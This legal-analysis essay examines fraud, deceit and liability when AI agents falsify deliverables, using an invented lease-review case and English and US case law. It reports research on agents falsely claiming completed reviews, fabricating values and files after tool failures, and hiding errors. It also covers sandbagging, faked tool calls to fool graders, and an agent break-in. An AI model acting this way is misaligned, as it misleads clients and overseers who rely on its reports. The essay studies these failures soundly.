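# Fraud, intent and liability when AI agents falsify the work they deliver

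## What a falsified deliverable is and which laws it engages

A falsified deliverable is work from an AI agent that contains invented content or a false account of how the agent produced it. An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that uses tools such as file search, a web browser or email to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Businesses now give agents work that once went to junior staff, such as reviewing contracts, writing software or compiling research. Sometimes the agent returns work that looks complete but contains findings with no basis in any document it read.

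If an employee falsified work, a lawyer would think first of fraud. In both English and United States law, fraud requires that a person knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true. When an agent falsifies work, the people who pass it on may not know it is false, and the program that produced it is not a person who can be sued or prosecuted. So it is often unclear whether such work is fraud, and who pays for the loss if it is not. Contract, consumer protection, negligence and product liability law have weaker intent requirements, and some have none. Few AI liability cases have reached the courts, as the lawyer Tom Whittaker points out in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, so most answers come from applying old rules to new facts.

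### Mistakes, inventions, false accounts and forged records

A deliverable is falsified if the agent invents a fact, gives a false account of its work or forges a record. Suppose an agent is asked to summarise a lease. If it finds no rent figure and writes down a plausible one, it has invented a fact. If it says it read a lease it never opened, it has given a false account of its work. If it writes a log entry recording that it opened the file at 10.42 when it did not, it has forged a record, which also spoils the evidence a client would later use to prove the other kinds of falsification. If it opens the lease and misreads the date on which the tenant may leave, it has made an honest mistake, and that alone does not make the deliverable falsified.

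People who use agents often complain that the agents give false accounts of their work. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a taxonomy of failures in delegated work, reports 679 cases in which agents misrepresented their own actions, compared with 213 in which they misrepresented their environment, 204 for their tools and 52 for the references they cited. One user described an agent that reported finishing a job on 15 files, but in one of them it had defined a function that nothing called.

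A false completion claim is an agent's statement that it did work which its own record of actions shows it did not do. This conflict with the record distinguishes a false claim from ordinary failure. *AgentSWE* (2026), a test in which coding agents build other agents, applies this distinction strictly. The researchers compare each final report with the recorded actions, the delivered files and the feedback the agent had received, and count the report as unsupported only if those contradict it. Failing a later test that the agent never saw does not count. One model called its web-research agent complete and validated, with every citation resolving, one round after an automated judge had found no matching citations. This method is convenient for lawyers because it relies on comparing the statement with the record and needs no theory of what the agent knew or wanted.

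One case that is harder to classify is a report that doesn't mention the work the agent skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which found that agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs, distinguishes reports that claim a complete review from reports that merely omit the gap. A client who ordered a review of everything will assume that a finished-looking summary covers everything, and courts have long been willing to treat a half-truth as a false statement. A report that omits the gap therefore counts as false whenever its form implies full coverage.

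In the other sort of case, the work is real but the description of it is wrong. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", although it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), which covers papers written by AI research agents, similarly separates fabricated numbers from misattributed ones. A person who made either mistake would be careless, not a liar. That difference matters much more in a fraud claim than in a claim that the supplier failed to deliver what it promised.

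### User, deployer, developer and client

The user is the person who gives the agent its task. The deployer is the business that uses the agent in its operations or offers it to customers. The developer is the company that trains the model or builds the agent product. There are often two developers, one that trains a general-purpose model and another that builds a specialised product on it. The client is the person or business that receives the deliverable and relies on it.

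One person or business can fill several of these roles. A software company that uses its own agent to write code for a customer is both developer and deployer, and the engineer who types the instruction is the user. A tenant who pays for a lease-checking app and uploads their own lease is both user and client.

### An invented example: the lease review

The facts below are invented, and they serve as the test case for each area of law.

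A client is buying a property with 200 leases and pays a firm £40,000 to review them. The firm's agent opens 130 of the leases, reports that it read all 200, and invents terms for the other 70. The client relies on the review and pays £5.0m for a property then worth £4.6m. The market later falls, reducing the property's value to £4.1m. The firm's contract caps its liability at £200,000.

What the firm and its people knew, and what they checked, differs between four variants:

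- **Variant A.** A partner in the firm knew that the agent had invented terms and sent the review out anyway.
- **Variant B.** A partner suspected it and chose not to look.
- **Variant C.** The firm believed the agent's report and checked nothing.
- **Variant D.** The agent invented the terms of only 5 leases. The firm compared a random 20 of the 200 with the originals and found nothing wrong.

The firm is the deployer, whoever in the firm set the task is the user, and the developer is an outside company that has no contract with the client. On the day of the purchase, the client has overpaid by £400,000, twice the cap. After the market fall, its loss is £900,000, of which £500,000 comes from the market and not from anything in the leases. All of it is pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from injury to a person or damage to property. Courts are more reluctant to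 compensate such loss outside a contract.

In variant D, 5 of the 200 leases are false, so the firm's random sample of 20 had about a 59% chance of containing none of them. That is the number of ways to draw 20 leases from the 195 sound ones divided by the number of ways to draw 20 from all 200. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one false lease, the firm would have had to compare about 90, nearly half the total. In variant C, where 70 leases are false, a sample of 20 would almost certainly have exposed the falsification, since it would miss every false lease only about once in ten thousand tries.

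### Civil and criminal liability, contract and tort

Criminal liability exposes a defendant to punishment. The state normally brings the case and must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case, a private party who has suffered loss sues another, usually for money. The person suing, called the claimant in England and the plaintiff in the United States, normally has the burden of proof, meaning that they must prove the facts. The usual civil standard is the balance of probabilities, which means more likely than not. Many American states require stronger evidence for fraud.

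Within civil law, contract law covers promises. A firm that agrees to review 200 leases and reviews only 130 has broken its promise. Tort law covers wrongs that do not depend on a promise, such as negligence and deceit, so it could apply to a developer who never dealt with the client. The same facts can support claims in both.

### The UKJT Legal Statement

The main attempt to work through these questions for English law is the Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms, which the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT) published on 7 July 2026. The taskforce is a LawtechUK initiative supported by the Ministry of Justice, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Its chair is Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales. Six barristers under Matthew Lavy KC wrote the text and consulted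 a wider group of professors and practising lawyers, whom LawtechUK names.

The statement does not bind courts, but it may still influence them. English courts have cited and followed the taskforce's earlier work on cryptocurrency, and Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will find this statement persuasive. According to the Law Gazette, Lavy stressed that the drafters had set out the current law and had deliberately given no opinion on what it should be.

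The statement's subject is liability for non-deliberate harm. Variants C and D of the lease review clearly fall within it. Variant A is a borderline case, although the drafters do discuss deceit. Whittaker lists competition claims, data protection, intellectual property and the formation of contracts by AI among the matters they left out. Wiggin's *AI and legal liability consultation launched on draft legal statement* records that the January 2026 consultation draft also excluded criminal law, so the statement is no guide to whether a prosecutor could charge anyone.

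The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft defines AI as "a technology that is autonomous". HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability* explains that "autonomous" here means able to generate outputs that nobody determined or programmed in advance. As a result, the link between input and output is unpredictable, the reasoning in between is opaque, and the human user has limited control over the result. The lease agent easily fits this definition, since nobody at the firm or the developer programmed it to make up a rent.

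The drafters start from the premise that AI is not a legal person. It cannot owe a duty or pay damages, so any liability has to attach to a human being or a company. This makes two further concepts important, attribution and vicarious liability. Attribution is the set of rules that treat one actor's act, statement or state of mind as another's. A court would need such rules to decide whether the agent's "I read all 200" counts as the firm's own statement. Vicarious liability is liability for a wrong that another person committed, typically an employer's liability for an employee's wrong. An AI agent is not a legal person, so its conduct does not fit that definition.

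The general conclusion is that English law can deal with AI harms without a special regime. Contracts will usually settle who bears a loss among the businesses in the supply chain, and negligence law will usually apply where there is no contract. In *Speech by the Master of the Rolls*, Vos (2026) said the practical reason for setting out the legal position is that reasonable certainty about liability gives people the confidence to adopt AI.

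Others in Britain are less satisfied. In September 2026 *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, complained that developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who are often weaker and worse placed to prevent harm. In November MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed inadequate liability and redress among ten critical gaps in the country's framework for AI safety, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). These criticisms do not really contradict the taskforce, because the law can be clear and still put the loss on the wrong party. The human rights committee objects largely to where the loss falls. The Law Society's vice president, Brett Dixon, came closer to disputing that the law is clear. He welcomed the statement but, according to Solicitors Journal's *AI liability clarified but gaps remain*,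 saw continuing uncertainty over standalone software and over harm with no evidence of negligence, which is roughly the position of the client in variant D.

### The legal routes

The table sets out the main routes to liability in English law. Most have close American counterparts, sometimes under other names. For example, negligent misstatement is called negligent misrepresentation in the United States.

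| Route | What it rests on | Intent, carelessness or neither |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal fraud | A dishonest false statement, made to gain something or cause loss, by someone who knows it is or might be untrue | Intent |
| Deceit (the civil wrong of fraud) | A false statement, made knowingly or recklessly and meant to be relied on, that causes loss | Intent that someone rely on it, plus knowledge or recklessness |
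| Misrepresentation Act 1967 | A false statement by one party that leads the other to enter a contract with it | Carelessness, which the maker of the statement must disprove |
| Breach of contract | A broken promise | Neither, if the promise was of a result; carelessness, if it was only to take care |
| Consumer deception | A misleading statement or practice likely to affect a consumer's decision | Neither, as a rule |
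| Professional negligence and negligent misstatement | Poor work, or a careless false statement, by someone who owed a duty of care | Carelessness |
| Vicarious liability | A wrong by a human employee in the course of the job | Neither in the employer; whatever the employee's wrong requires |
| Strict product liability | A defective product that causes death, injury or damage to private property | Neither |

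Recklessness in the law of deceit means making a statement without caring whether it is true. It is worse than carelessness, and a person who honestly believes something foolish is not reckless in this sense. Misrepresentation is a false statement that leads someone into a contract, and it may be fraudulent, negligent or innocent. Strict liability requires neither intent nor carelessness.

A claim that does not require intent can still be difficult to bring. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* explains that a negligence claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and so caused a sufficiently foreseeable loss. The lease client cannot bring a product liability claim because its loss is purely financial. A contract claim can be the simplest. According to the UKJT's consultation text, as reported by HSF Kramer, a supplier that warrants that a system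 will reach a stated accuracy is in breach if the system falls short, however careful the supplier was. In the lease review, much therefore depends on whether the firm promised to read 200 leases or to take reasonable care in reviewing them.

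## How often agents falsify work, and whether it is lying

In the lease review, the agent opened 130 of 200 files and said it had read them all. Researchers have measured how often real agents do this by comparing the agents' final reports with logs of their actions, and have found that it is common in long review tasks. It is harder to settle whether the agent is lying, because a lie requires the speaker to believe the statement is false and to intend to deceive.

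### False claims of a complete review

The experiment closest to the lease review is OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks that *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* introduced in September 2026. The tasks were a security audit of a billing service, a review of cloud infrastructure settings, a decision on whether to release payments software, a check of mathematical proofs, and a planning brief based on a software team's backlog. Each involved 100 to 519 files, and the commercial models could take in all of a task's files at once. The researchers left all the tools working and did not tell the agents to cheat. They also asked each agent to say how it had scoped its review.

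The study covered 12 models, eight commercial and four open-weight (anyone can download them). Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line from it that appeared in no other file. Seeing the file's name did not count, but an agent could get credit for a whole lease after reading one clause. Lines read by a subagent (a second agent that does part of the work for the first) also counted.

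Even by this generous rule, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (the 67.9% mentioned earlier). Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared each report with the list of untouched files. It judged the reports from 80.4% of these incomplete runs misleading because they either claimed a complete review or did not disclose the gap.

| What the agent did and reported | Runs | Share of planted defects missed |
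|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 (32.1%) | 32.4% |
| Left files out and said so | 152 (13.3%) | 76.8% |
| Left files out and did not mention it | 213 (18.7%) | 42.0% |
| Left files out and claimed a complete review | 409 (35.9%) | 58.2% |

The researchers had planted defects in the files, such as a disabled response to a fraud alarm. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file. The false claim did not cause the misses. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, probably in part because admissions were more frequent in the proof task, whose defects were harder to spot. But unlike an admission, a false claim gives the client no reason to check the work again.

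For every model, most incomplete runs were misleading, with shares ranging from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Opus 5 never left a gap unmentioned, but it made 36 false claims in 100 runs. Grok-4.6 made 8 false claims but left the gap unmentioned 54 times.

In a separate experiment with six models, requiring agents to use subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%. Among incomplete reviews, the share that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. But because far fewer reviews were incomplete, the number of misleading reviews fell from about 276 to 183 per 600 reviews.

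Like the AgentSWE test, OverclaimBench compares the agent's report with the record, so it needs no finding about intent. An agent that lied and an agent that lost track of its progress get the same label if each claims to have read a file it never opened. The 80.4% is therefore not a rate of lying. It also isn't a rate for agent work in general, because the researchers designed the tasks to be demanding and adjusted them mainly by trying them on Claude Opus. They warn against applying the figures elsewhere. They also measured only false claims about what an agent had covered, whereas the lease agent invented the contents of the files it had skipped.

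### What triggers fabrication

Agents are more likely to invent an answer when a tool fails silently. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced agents to call a tool that returned nothing usable, then classified the agents' replies. The questions asked for exact values from fictional company systems, such as a bank account balance. A reply counted as dishonest if it gave a value the tool had not supplied, or if it refused and blamed a nonexistent policy. Their main model, the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave dishonest replies in about 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt.

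The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's response indicated the failure. When the response carried an error status, the model was never dishonest under the researchers' standard business prompt. When the status was "ok" but a redaction mark replaced the value, the rate reached 45.3%. That figure may overstate how often the model made up a value, because the researchers also counted replies that repeated unusable text as if it were the answer, such as giving an account balance as "#Zx!!".

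Under the business prompt, the rate fell from 14.10% to 0.87% when the researchers added an instruction requiring the agent, before answering, to write a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed. Adding the same instruction to the prompts of three existing agent frameworks, which are software kits for building agents, reduced dishonesty by a factor of two to five. None of the nine frameworks the researchers audited included instructions for what the agent should do when a tool fails, which bears on whether a deployer took enough care.

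Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, used a more realistic setting, with a real file system, working databases and 30 tasks of several steps each. They introduced faults into 2,100 runs of four models, and 17.3% of those runs ended in a wrong or unsupported answer stated as fact. The type of fault mattered more than the model:

| Fault | Fabricated answer | Honest report of failure |
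|---|---|---|
| Part of the data missing, no error shown | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Garbled output | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% |

In the remaining runs the agent gave the right answer. Kaynar and colleagues trace most of the fabrication to what they call silent ingestion, in which the agent accepts faulty data as valid and builds an answer on it, so many of these "fabrications" are honest mistakes. In one example, a truncated file gave an agent half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. Telling agents never to fabricate a value lowered the overall rate from 17.3% to 13.7% but did not help with missing data, because an agent cannot report a gap it has not noticed.

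An explicit error message does not guarantee honesty, however. In December 2025 Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, tested 11 models on 200 tasks that broken tools or missing files made impossible to complete as asked. They defined deception by comparing the agent's final report with its action record. If Φ equals 1 when a task looks successful and 0 when it looks failed, an agent deceives whenever

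Φ(report, goal) > Φ(record, goal),

that is, when the report indicates success and the record indicates failure. When the agents could not open the file they needed, they failed to report this in 62.5% of cases on average. When the user asked them to download a document that did not exist, they wrote a fake one and passed it off as real in 45% of cases. Newer models have since replaced all 11, which included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, so the percentages are out of date.

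Task design is a more likely explanation than model age for why these agents hid failures that Gemini 2.5 Flash reported in the test by Sethi and colleagues. Age does not explain the difference, because Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model from the same series, hid half of its file-reading failures from the user. Many of these agents' tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as a choice from a list, which left no obvious place for "I could not open the file". When Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement, one DeepSeek model's rate of hidden failures fell from 87.5% to 47.5%. The added instruction that worked so well for Gemini 2.5 Flash also gave it a place to report failure.

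False claims may also be rarer where someone other than the agent can check the result. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations and looked for false successes, such as an agent telling a customer it has issued a refund when the database has no record of one. False successes made up 45% and 48% of failures in the airline and retail settings, where only the agent could change the records. They made up 3% in the telecom setting, where the simulated customer could independently check the state of the system. Advani does not treat this as proof that checking deters false claims, because only one setting allowed it and that setting differed from the others in other ways. Most conversations ended well, and false successes made up about 6% of the total.

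### What developers and users report

Users have also complained publicly about this behaviour outside experiments. In *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users of coding tools had posted on the software site GitHub. In 86, the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had, and in 53 it forged supporting evidence. One agent caused a crash and then produced a false history of changes to the code. These reports show that agents forge records in ordinary use, but not how often, because people post when something goes wrong.

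Developers disclose some of this in system cards, which they publish with a new model to describe its tests and risks. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* notes that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in its coding traffic. Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its cards for the Claude 5 models, including the 9 June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a summary of that card, Anthropic examined 886 internal work sessions and found that Mythos 5 presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort.

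The June card also contains evidence of improvement. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026) cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest summaries of coding work, down from 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Fable 5 falsely claimed a complete review in 39 of 100 OverclaimBench runs. The tests measure different things, and a model that summarises its code honestly may still exaggerate how many files it read. A buyer who relies on the lower figure could badly misjudge the risk in a job like the lease review.

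Later system cards report mixed results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, acknowledges that the model can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. In September Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often obeyed operators' instructions to assert things it knew were false. Anthropic's monitoring of Mythos 5.1 found no long-horizon strategic deception.

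The November card for Mythos 5.2 reports that in 43% of audit transcripts the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this shape a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little idea of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. If models are more honest when they suspect a test, the published rates of falsification are too low.

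### Why training may produce false reports

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a grader (usually automated) scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader receives only the final report, it may score a confident claim of completion higher than an honest admission that 70 files remain unread, and training would then make such admissions less likely. OpenAI similarly attributed false claims by its o3 model to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

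A second explanation is that the training tasks are too easy. If the model always does the work it reports, training never separates finishing a job from claiming to have finished it, even if the grader is hard to fool. The model claims to have finished when it hasn't only later, when a customer gives it a long, tedious job. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* proposes both explanations but does not test them.

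Some evidence suggests that graders are easy to fool. Advani asked five language models to pick out false successes from records of agents' work. The best model scored below 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the models tended to treat confident closing language as a sign of success. A grader with the same weakness, if used in training, would reward agents for sounding as if they had finished the task.

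In July 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, looked directly for the effect of such training (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They took an early and a late snapshot of o3 from a training run without safety training, then trained copies of each on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The copies then faced a coding task in which they had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty or break it to finish.

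The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 9% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model's belief about the grader mattered much more later in training, and the model often stated its choice explicitly in its written reasoning. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to say what it expects a grader to reward, but weaker evidence about the agents that businesses use, which have also had safety training.

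Safety training has not removed the problem. In response to o3's false claims, OpenAI trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. In OverclaimBench, 93.6% of incomplete reviews by the later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading.

### Whether a false report is a lie

Lying, as ordinarily understood, means making a false statement that the speaker believes to be false, in order to mislead someone. For agents, the easiest of these conditions to establish is that the statement was false. In 409 of the OverclaimBench runs, the agent claimed a complete review in its report, but the log showed that the review was incomplete. In another 213, the agent did not mention this gap in its report. Those reports misled the user, but a report can mislead without containing a false sentence, so most people would call them deceptive rather than lies.

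The evidence on whether agents believe their false claims varies from case to case. Sometimes an agent has logged that it lacked the information it went on to give. Guo and colleagues describe an agent that searched for the dose of a drug, logged "Dose found: None", and then gave the user a specific dose. In OverclaimBench, agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it, which losing count of a few files would not explain. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers found signs of concealment inside the model while it was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of it.

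In other cases the agent probably did not know its claim was false. An agent that reads truncated data has no sign that anything is missing, and an agent that repeats a subagent's false claim may have no reason to doubt it. In the OverclaimBench proof task, some agents read a flawed step, restated it in its correct textbook form, and certified that they had checked the argument line by line. They may have recognised a familiar proof and never compared it with the one on the page. Written reasoning can also mislead. Advani found that the model with the highest rate of false success, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, used its reasoning to argue that an action must have worked, without checking whether it had.

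The lease agent never opened 70 leases, and nothing in its log could have been mistaken for their contents. This makes it much more like the agent with the missing drug dose than the agent with half a sales table. But even though the log showed that the leases were unopened, the agent may not have believed this when it wrote the report. It may have produced the sort of sentence that usually ends a review, without regard to whether it was true. If a person did that, it would count as recklessness under the law of deceit.

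Intent to mislead is the hardest condition to show. Guo and colleagues argue that the behaviour needs no explicit goal of deceiving, since weak signals of failure and a habit of giving complete-looking answers are enough to produce it. In the test by Sethi and colleagues, adding a status line worked, which fits this view, because an agent trying to mislead the user could have written "OK" and carried on. But the result also fits a model that acts to gain approval and has just learned that honesty will earn it.

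In a few documented cases, the intent to deceive is hard to deny. Højmark and colleagues recount one from a Claude Mythos system card, in which Anthropic described a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers and submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Another comes from the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation organisation METR found clear signs of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, when agents expected a scorer to inspect their records. In both cases the agent was trying to fool whoever was grading it. No comparable evidence shows that agents commonly set out to fool clients. A client may be misled only because they read a report that the agent shaped for a grader.

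### A formal definition, applied to a fabricated file

Some researchers avoid arguments about what a program really thinks by defining belief and intention through behaviour. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) does this with structural causal games, which are diagrams of how agents' decisions and other facts affect one another. Under its definition, an agent S deceives another agent T about a proposition when:

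1. S intentionally causes T's decision;
2. T falsely believes the proposition;
3. S does not believe it.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though the proposition were true and its behaviour responds to whether it is true.

In one case, a user asks for a policy report that does not exist. The agent writes one, saves it under the requested name and claims to have downloaded it. The proposition is that the file came from the web. The second condition holds because the user relies on the file as genuine and would have acted differently if told the truth.

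Whether an agent meets the third condition depends on which of its actions one examines. After creating such files, the agents that Guo and colleagues tested read and analysed them as if they were genuine downloads, which looks like belief. But an agent that believed it had downloaded the file would have had no reason to write it. At least when writing it, the agent did not act as though the file came from the web, and that is enough to meet the condition. The agent that added up half a sales table would not meet it, because everything it did was consistent with having all the rows. The definition therefore separates a fabricated file from an honest mistake, which comparing the report with the record cannot do.

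The first condition depends on why the agent wrote the file. One way to test for intention is to change what the agent can achieve and see whether its behaviour changes. An agent that would write the fake report even when nobody was going to read or score it was not doing so to influence the user's decision, but if it stops once fabrication no longer gets the work accepted, it probably was. The experiment with the o3 snapshots worked this way, and the late snapshot's behaviour changed sharply. If a model like that treated the user's acceptance as it treated the grader's approval, a file it fabricated would probably count as deception.

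The definition is also broader than the ordinary idea of a lie, because the agent only has to intend the user to make a particular decision, not to be wrong. An agent that fabricates a file to get its work accepted would still be lying under this definition, even if it is indifferent to whether the user ends up misled. Whether a court should attribute any intention to a program is a separate question, and evidence of intention would be hard to obtain in any case. A client with the agent's log can show that the agent never opened 70 leases, but showing why it claimed otherwise could mean rerunning the same model under altered conditions, and the client would need the developer's cooperation to retrain copies of the model as the o3 researchers did.

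## Deceit: what the people who pass the work on must have known

Deceit depends on the state of mind of the person who made the statement to the client. In the lease review, that person is the partner who sent out the review, so the client can sue the firm for deceit without showing why the agent claimed to have read 70 leases it never opened. A claim over the invented terms fails if the partner honestly believed the review, even if the agent in some sense lied, but it can succeed if the partner knew the terms were false, even if the agent had only made a mistake.

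### The elements of deceit

In English law, a claimant must prove six things:

1. The defendant made a statement of fact, in words or by conduct.
2. The statement was false.
3. The defendant knew it was false, or had no honest belief that it was true.
4. The defendant intended the claimant to act on it.
5. The claimant did act on it.
6. The claimant suffered loss as a result.

American courts use a similar list. In *Nielsen v. Adams*, a 1986 Nebraska case reprinted in Open Casebook's *Misrepresentation*, a buyer saw a pump in the basement and asked the seller whether there had been water problems anywhere else in it. She answered, "Absolutely not." About a month after he took possession, rain flooded the basement, and he found wall studs behind the panelling that had been rotting for years. The seller admitted hiding earlier leaks but said she had believed the problem was solved. The trial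 judge listed "intent to deceive" as a separate element, and the jury found for the seller. The Nebraska Supreme Court ordered a new trial. The buyer had to prove that she knew her answer was false or gave it recklessly, and that she meant him to rely on it, but he did not have to prove any further bad motive.

Motive is also irrelevant to deceit in English law. A partner who sends out a review they know to be false commits deceit, whether they do it because the client is in a hurry, to spare a colleague embarrassment, or to cheat the client.

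Most elements of deceit are easy to prove in the lease review. The review states the terms of 200 leases, and some of those terms are invented. The firm wrote it to help a buyer decide whether to buy, and the buyer paid £400,000 too much.

English and American law differ on the fifth element. In the United States, the plaintiff's reliance must also have been reasonable or justifiable. *A Wrong Turn* (2018), an article in the Georgetown Law Journal, contrasts this requirement with the law in the rest of the common law world. In England, a person who lied cannot escape liability by arguing that the victim should have checked. An American firm could therefore argue that a buyer who paid £200 a lease for an AI review, and read a warning that the output might contain errors, was not justified in relying on it. That argument would be weak in the lease review, because the client hired the firm to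 avoid reading 200 leases itself.

### Honest belief

The third element is the hardest to prove. The leading English authority is *Derry v Peek* (1889), a decision of the House of Lords, then the highest court. It is still good law, as LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* confirmed in March 2026.

In 1883 the directors of a tramway company issued a prospectus saying that the company had the right to use steam power instead of horses. But its Act of Parliament allowed steam only with the consent of the Board of Trade, a government department. The Board allowed steam on only parts of the line, and the company failed. Sir Henry Peek, who had bought shares, sued the directors. They testified that they had regarded the Board's consent as a formality because the Board had seen their plans and raised no objection. The House of Lords believed them and held that they were not liable.

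Lord Herschell, who gave the leading opinion, said that a false statement is fraudulent if its maker (1) knows it is false, (2) does not believe it, or (3) is reckless, meaning "careless whether it be true or false". He treated the third case as an example of the second, because someone who does not care whether a statement is true cannot really believe it. In all three cases, the maker lacks an honest belief that the statement is true.

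The Court of Appeal had held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for their belief. Lord Herschell rejected this, saying that making a false statement through want of care "falls far short of" fraud. Weak grounds still matter as evidence, because a belief can be so baseless that a court will not accept that the defendant really held it.

One of the directors, Moore, was in a similar position to the firm in variant C, which believed the agent's report and checked nothing. The company's solicitors had wrongly told the board that everything was in order for the use of steam. Moore believed them, so he was not liable for deceit.

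Recklessness in this sense is easy to confuse with deliberate blindness and gross carelessness. The partner is reckless if they have no idea whether the lease review is right but send it out anyway to meet a five o'clock deadline. They are deliberately blind if they notice that the agent finished 200 leases in nine minutes, suspect that it skipped some, and leave the log unopened for fear of what it contains. Lord Herschell said that a person who "shut his eyes to the facts" would be just as fraudulent as one who knew them. But if the partner assumes that the software works and never thinks about the risk, they are careless, and even gross carelessness is not deceit. In *Taylor v Ashton* (1843), on which Lord Herschell relied, a jury cleared a bank's directors of fraud but found them grossly negligent, and the court held that they were not liable.

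For deliberate blindness, the House of Lords required a suspicion aimed at specific facts and a deliberate decision not to confirm them in *Manifest Shipping v Uni-Polaris* (2001), a marine insurance case. A partner who thinks "it can't have read the scanned leases" has such a suspicion, but the thought that "AI sometimes gets things wrong" is too vague to count.

### "We reviewed all 200 leases"

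The American rule appears in section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatements are summaries of the common law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practising lawyers, and American courts often follow them. Under section 526, a misrepresentation is fraudulent if its maker:

- (a) knows or believes that the matter is not as they represent it to be;
- (b) does not have the confidence in its accuracy that they state or imply; or
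- (c) knows that they do not have the basis for it that they state or imply.

Under (b) and (c), a person can commit fraud about a fact they believe to be true. Prosser and Keeton's textbook on torts, which the Nebraska court quoted in *Nielsen*, explains that someone who claims to know something, while aware that they don't, intends to deceive others about "the extent of his information". A surveyor who says "I measured the plot and it is two acres" has lied if they only guessed, even if they were confident in the guess.

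A falsified deliverable often includes this sort of statement. The lease review states what the leases provide, such as the rent for a particular shop, and how the firm found this out. In variant C, the firm believed the rents the agent reported, so a claim over the rents faces the same difficulty as Peek's claim. But "we reviewed all 200 leases" is a statement about the firm's own work, and the firm knows what its own people did. If the client would take "we" to mean that a person had read each lease, and the firm knew that nobody had, the statement is fraudulent under (a) and (c).

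The result depends heavily on the firm's wording. If the firm told the client in the engagement letter that an AI agent would read the leases, "we reviewed" may mean only that the firm ran its agent over them, which the firm in variant C believed it had done. "Our lawyers verified the agent's findings" could not be read that way. A bare list of lease terms falls in between, because a firm that states terms without qualification may imply that somebody competent has checked them.

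English law also covers the clear cases, but on a different basis. A firm that says its lawyers read the leases when it knows they did not has knowingly made a false statement of fact, which is the first state of mind in *Derry v Peek*. The two systems differ more when the firm only implies that it has a good basis for what it says. Lord Herschell approved an earlier judge's view that a person who makes a statement for others to act on vouches for their own belief in it. Under section 526, they also vouch for any basis they imply. English courts do sometimes find an implied claim to have reasonable grounds, especially when the speaker knows much more than the listener, but the claimant would have to prove that the speaker knew those grounds were missing.

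The client must also link its loss to the false statement about the work. It has a good argument in variant C, because if it had known that nobody had checked the agent's output, it could have insisted on a check before paying £5.0m. Even a small sample would almost certainly have exposed the inventions. In variant D, the firm checked a sample and found nothing wrong. A client told the truth about that process might well have gone ahead at the same price, so an exaggerated "we" may have made no difference.

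| Variant | Claim over the invented lease terms | Claim over "we reviewed all 200 leases" |
|---|---|---|
| A: partner knew | Deceit | Deceit |
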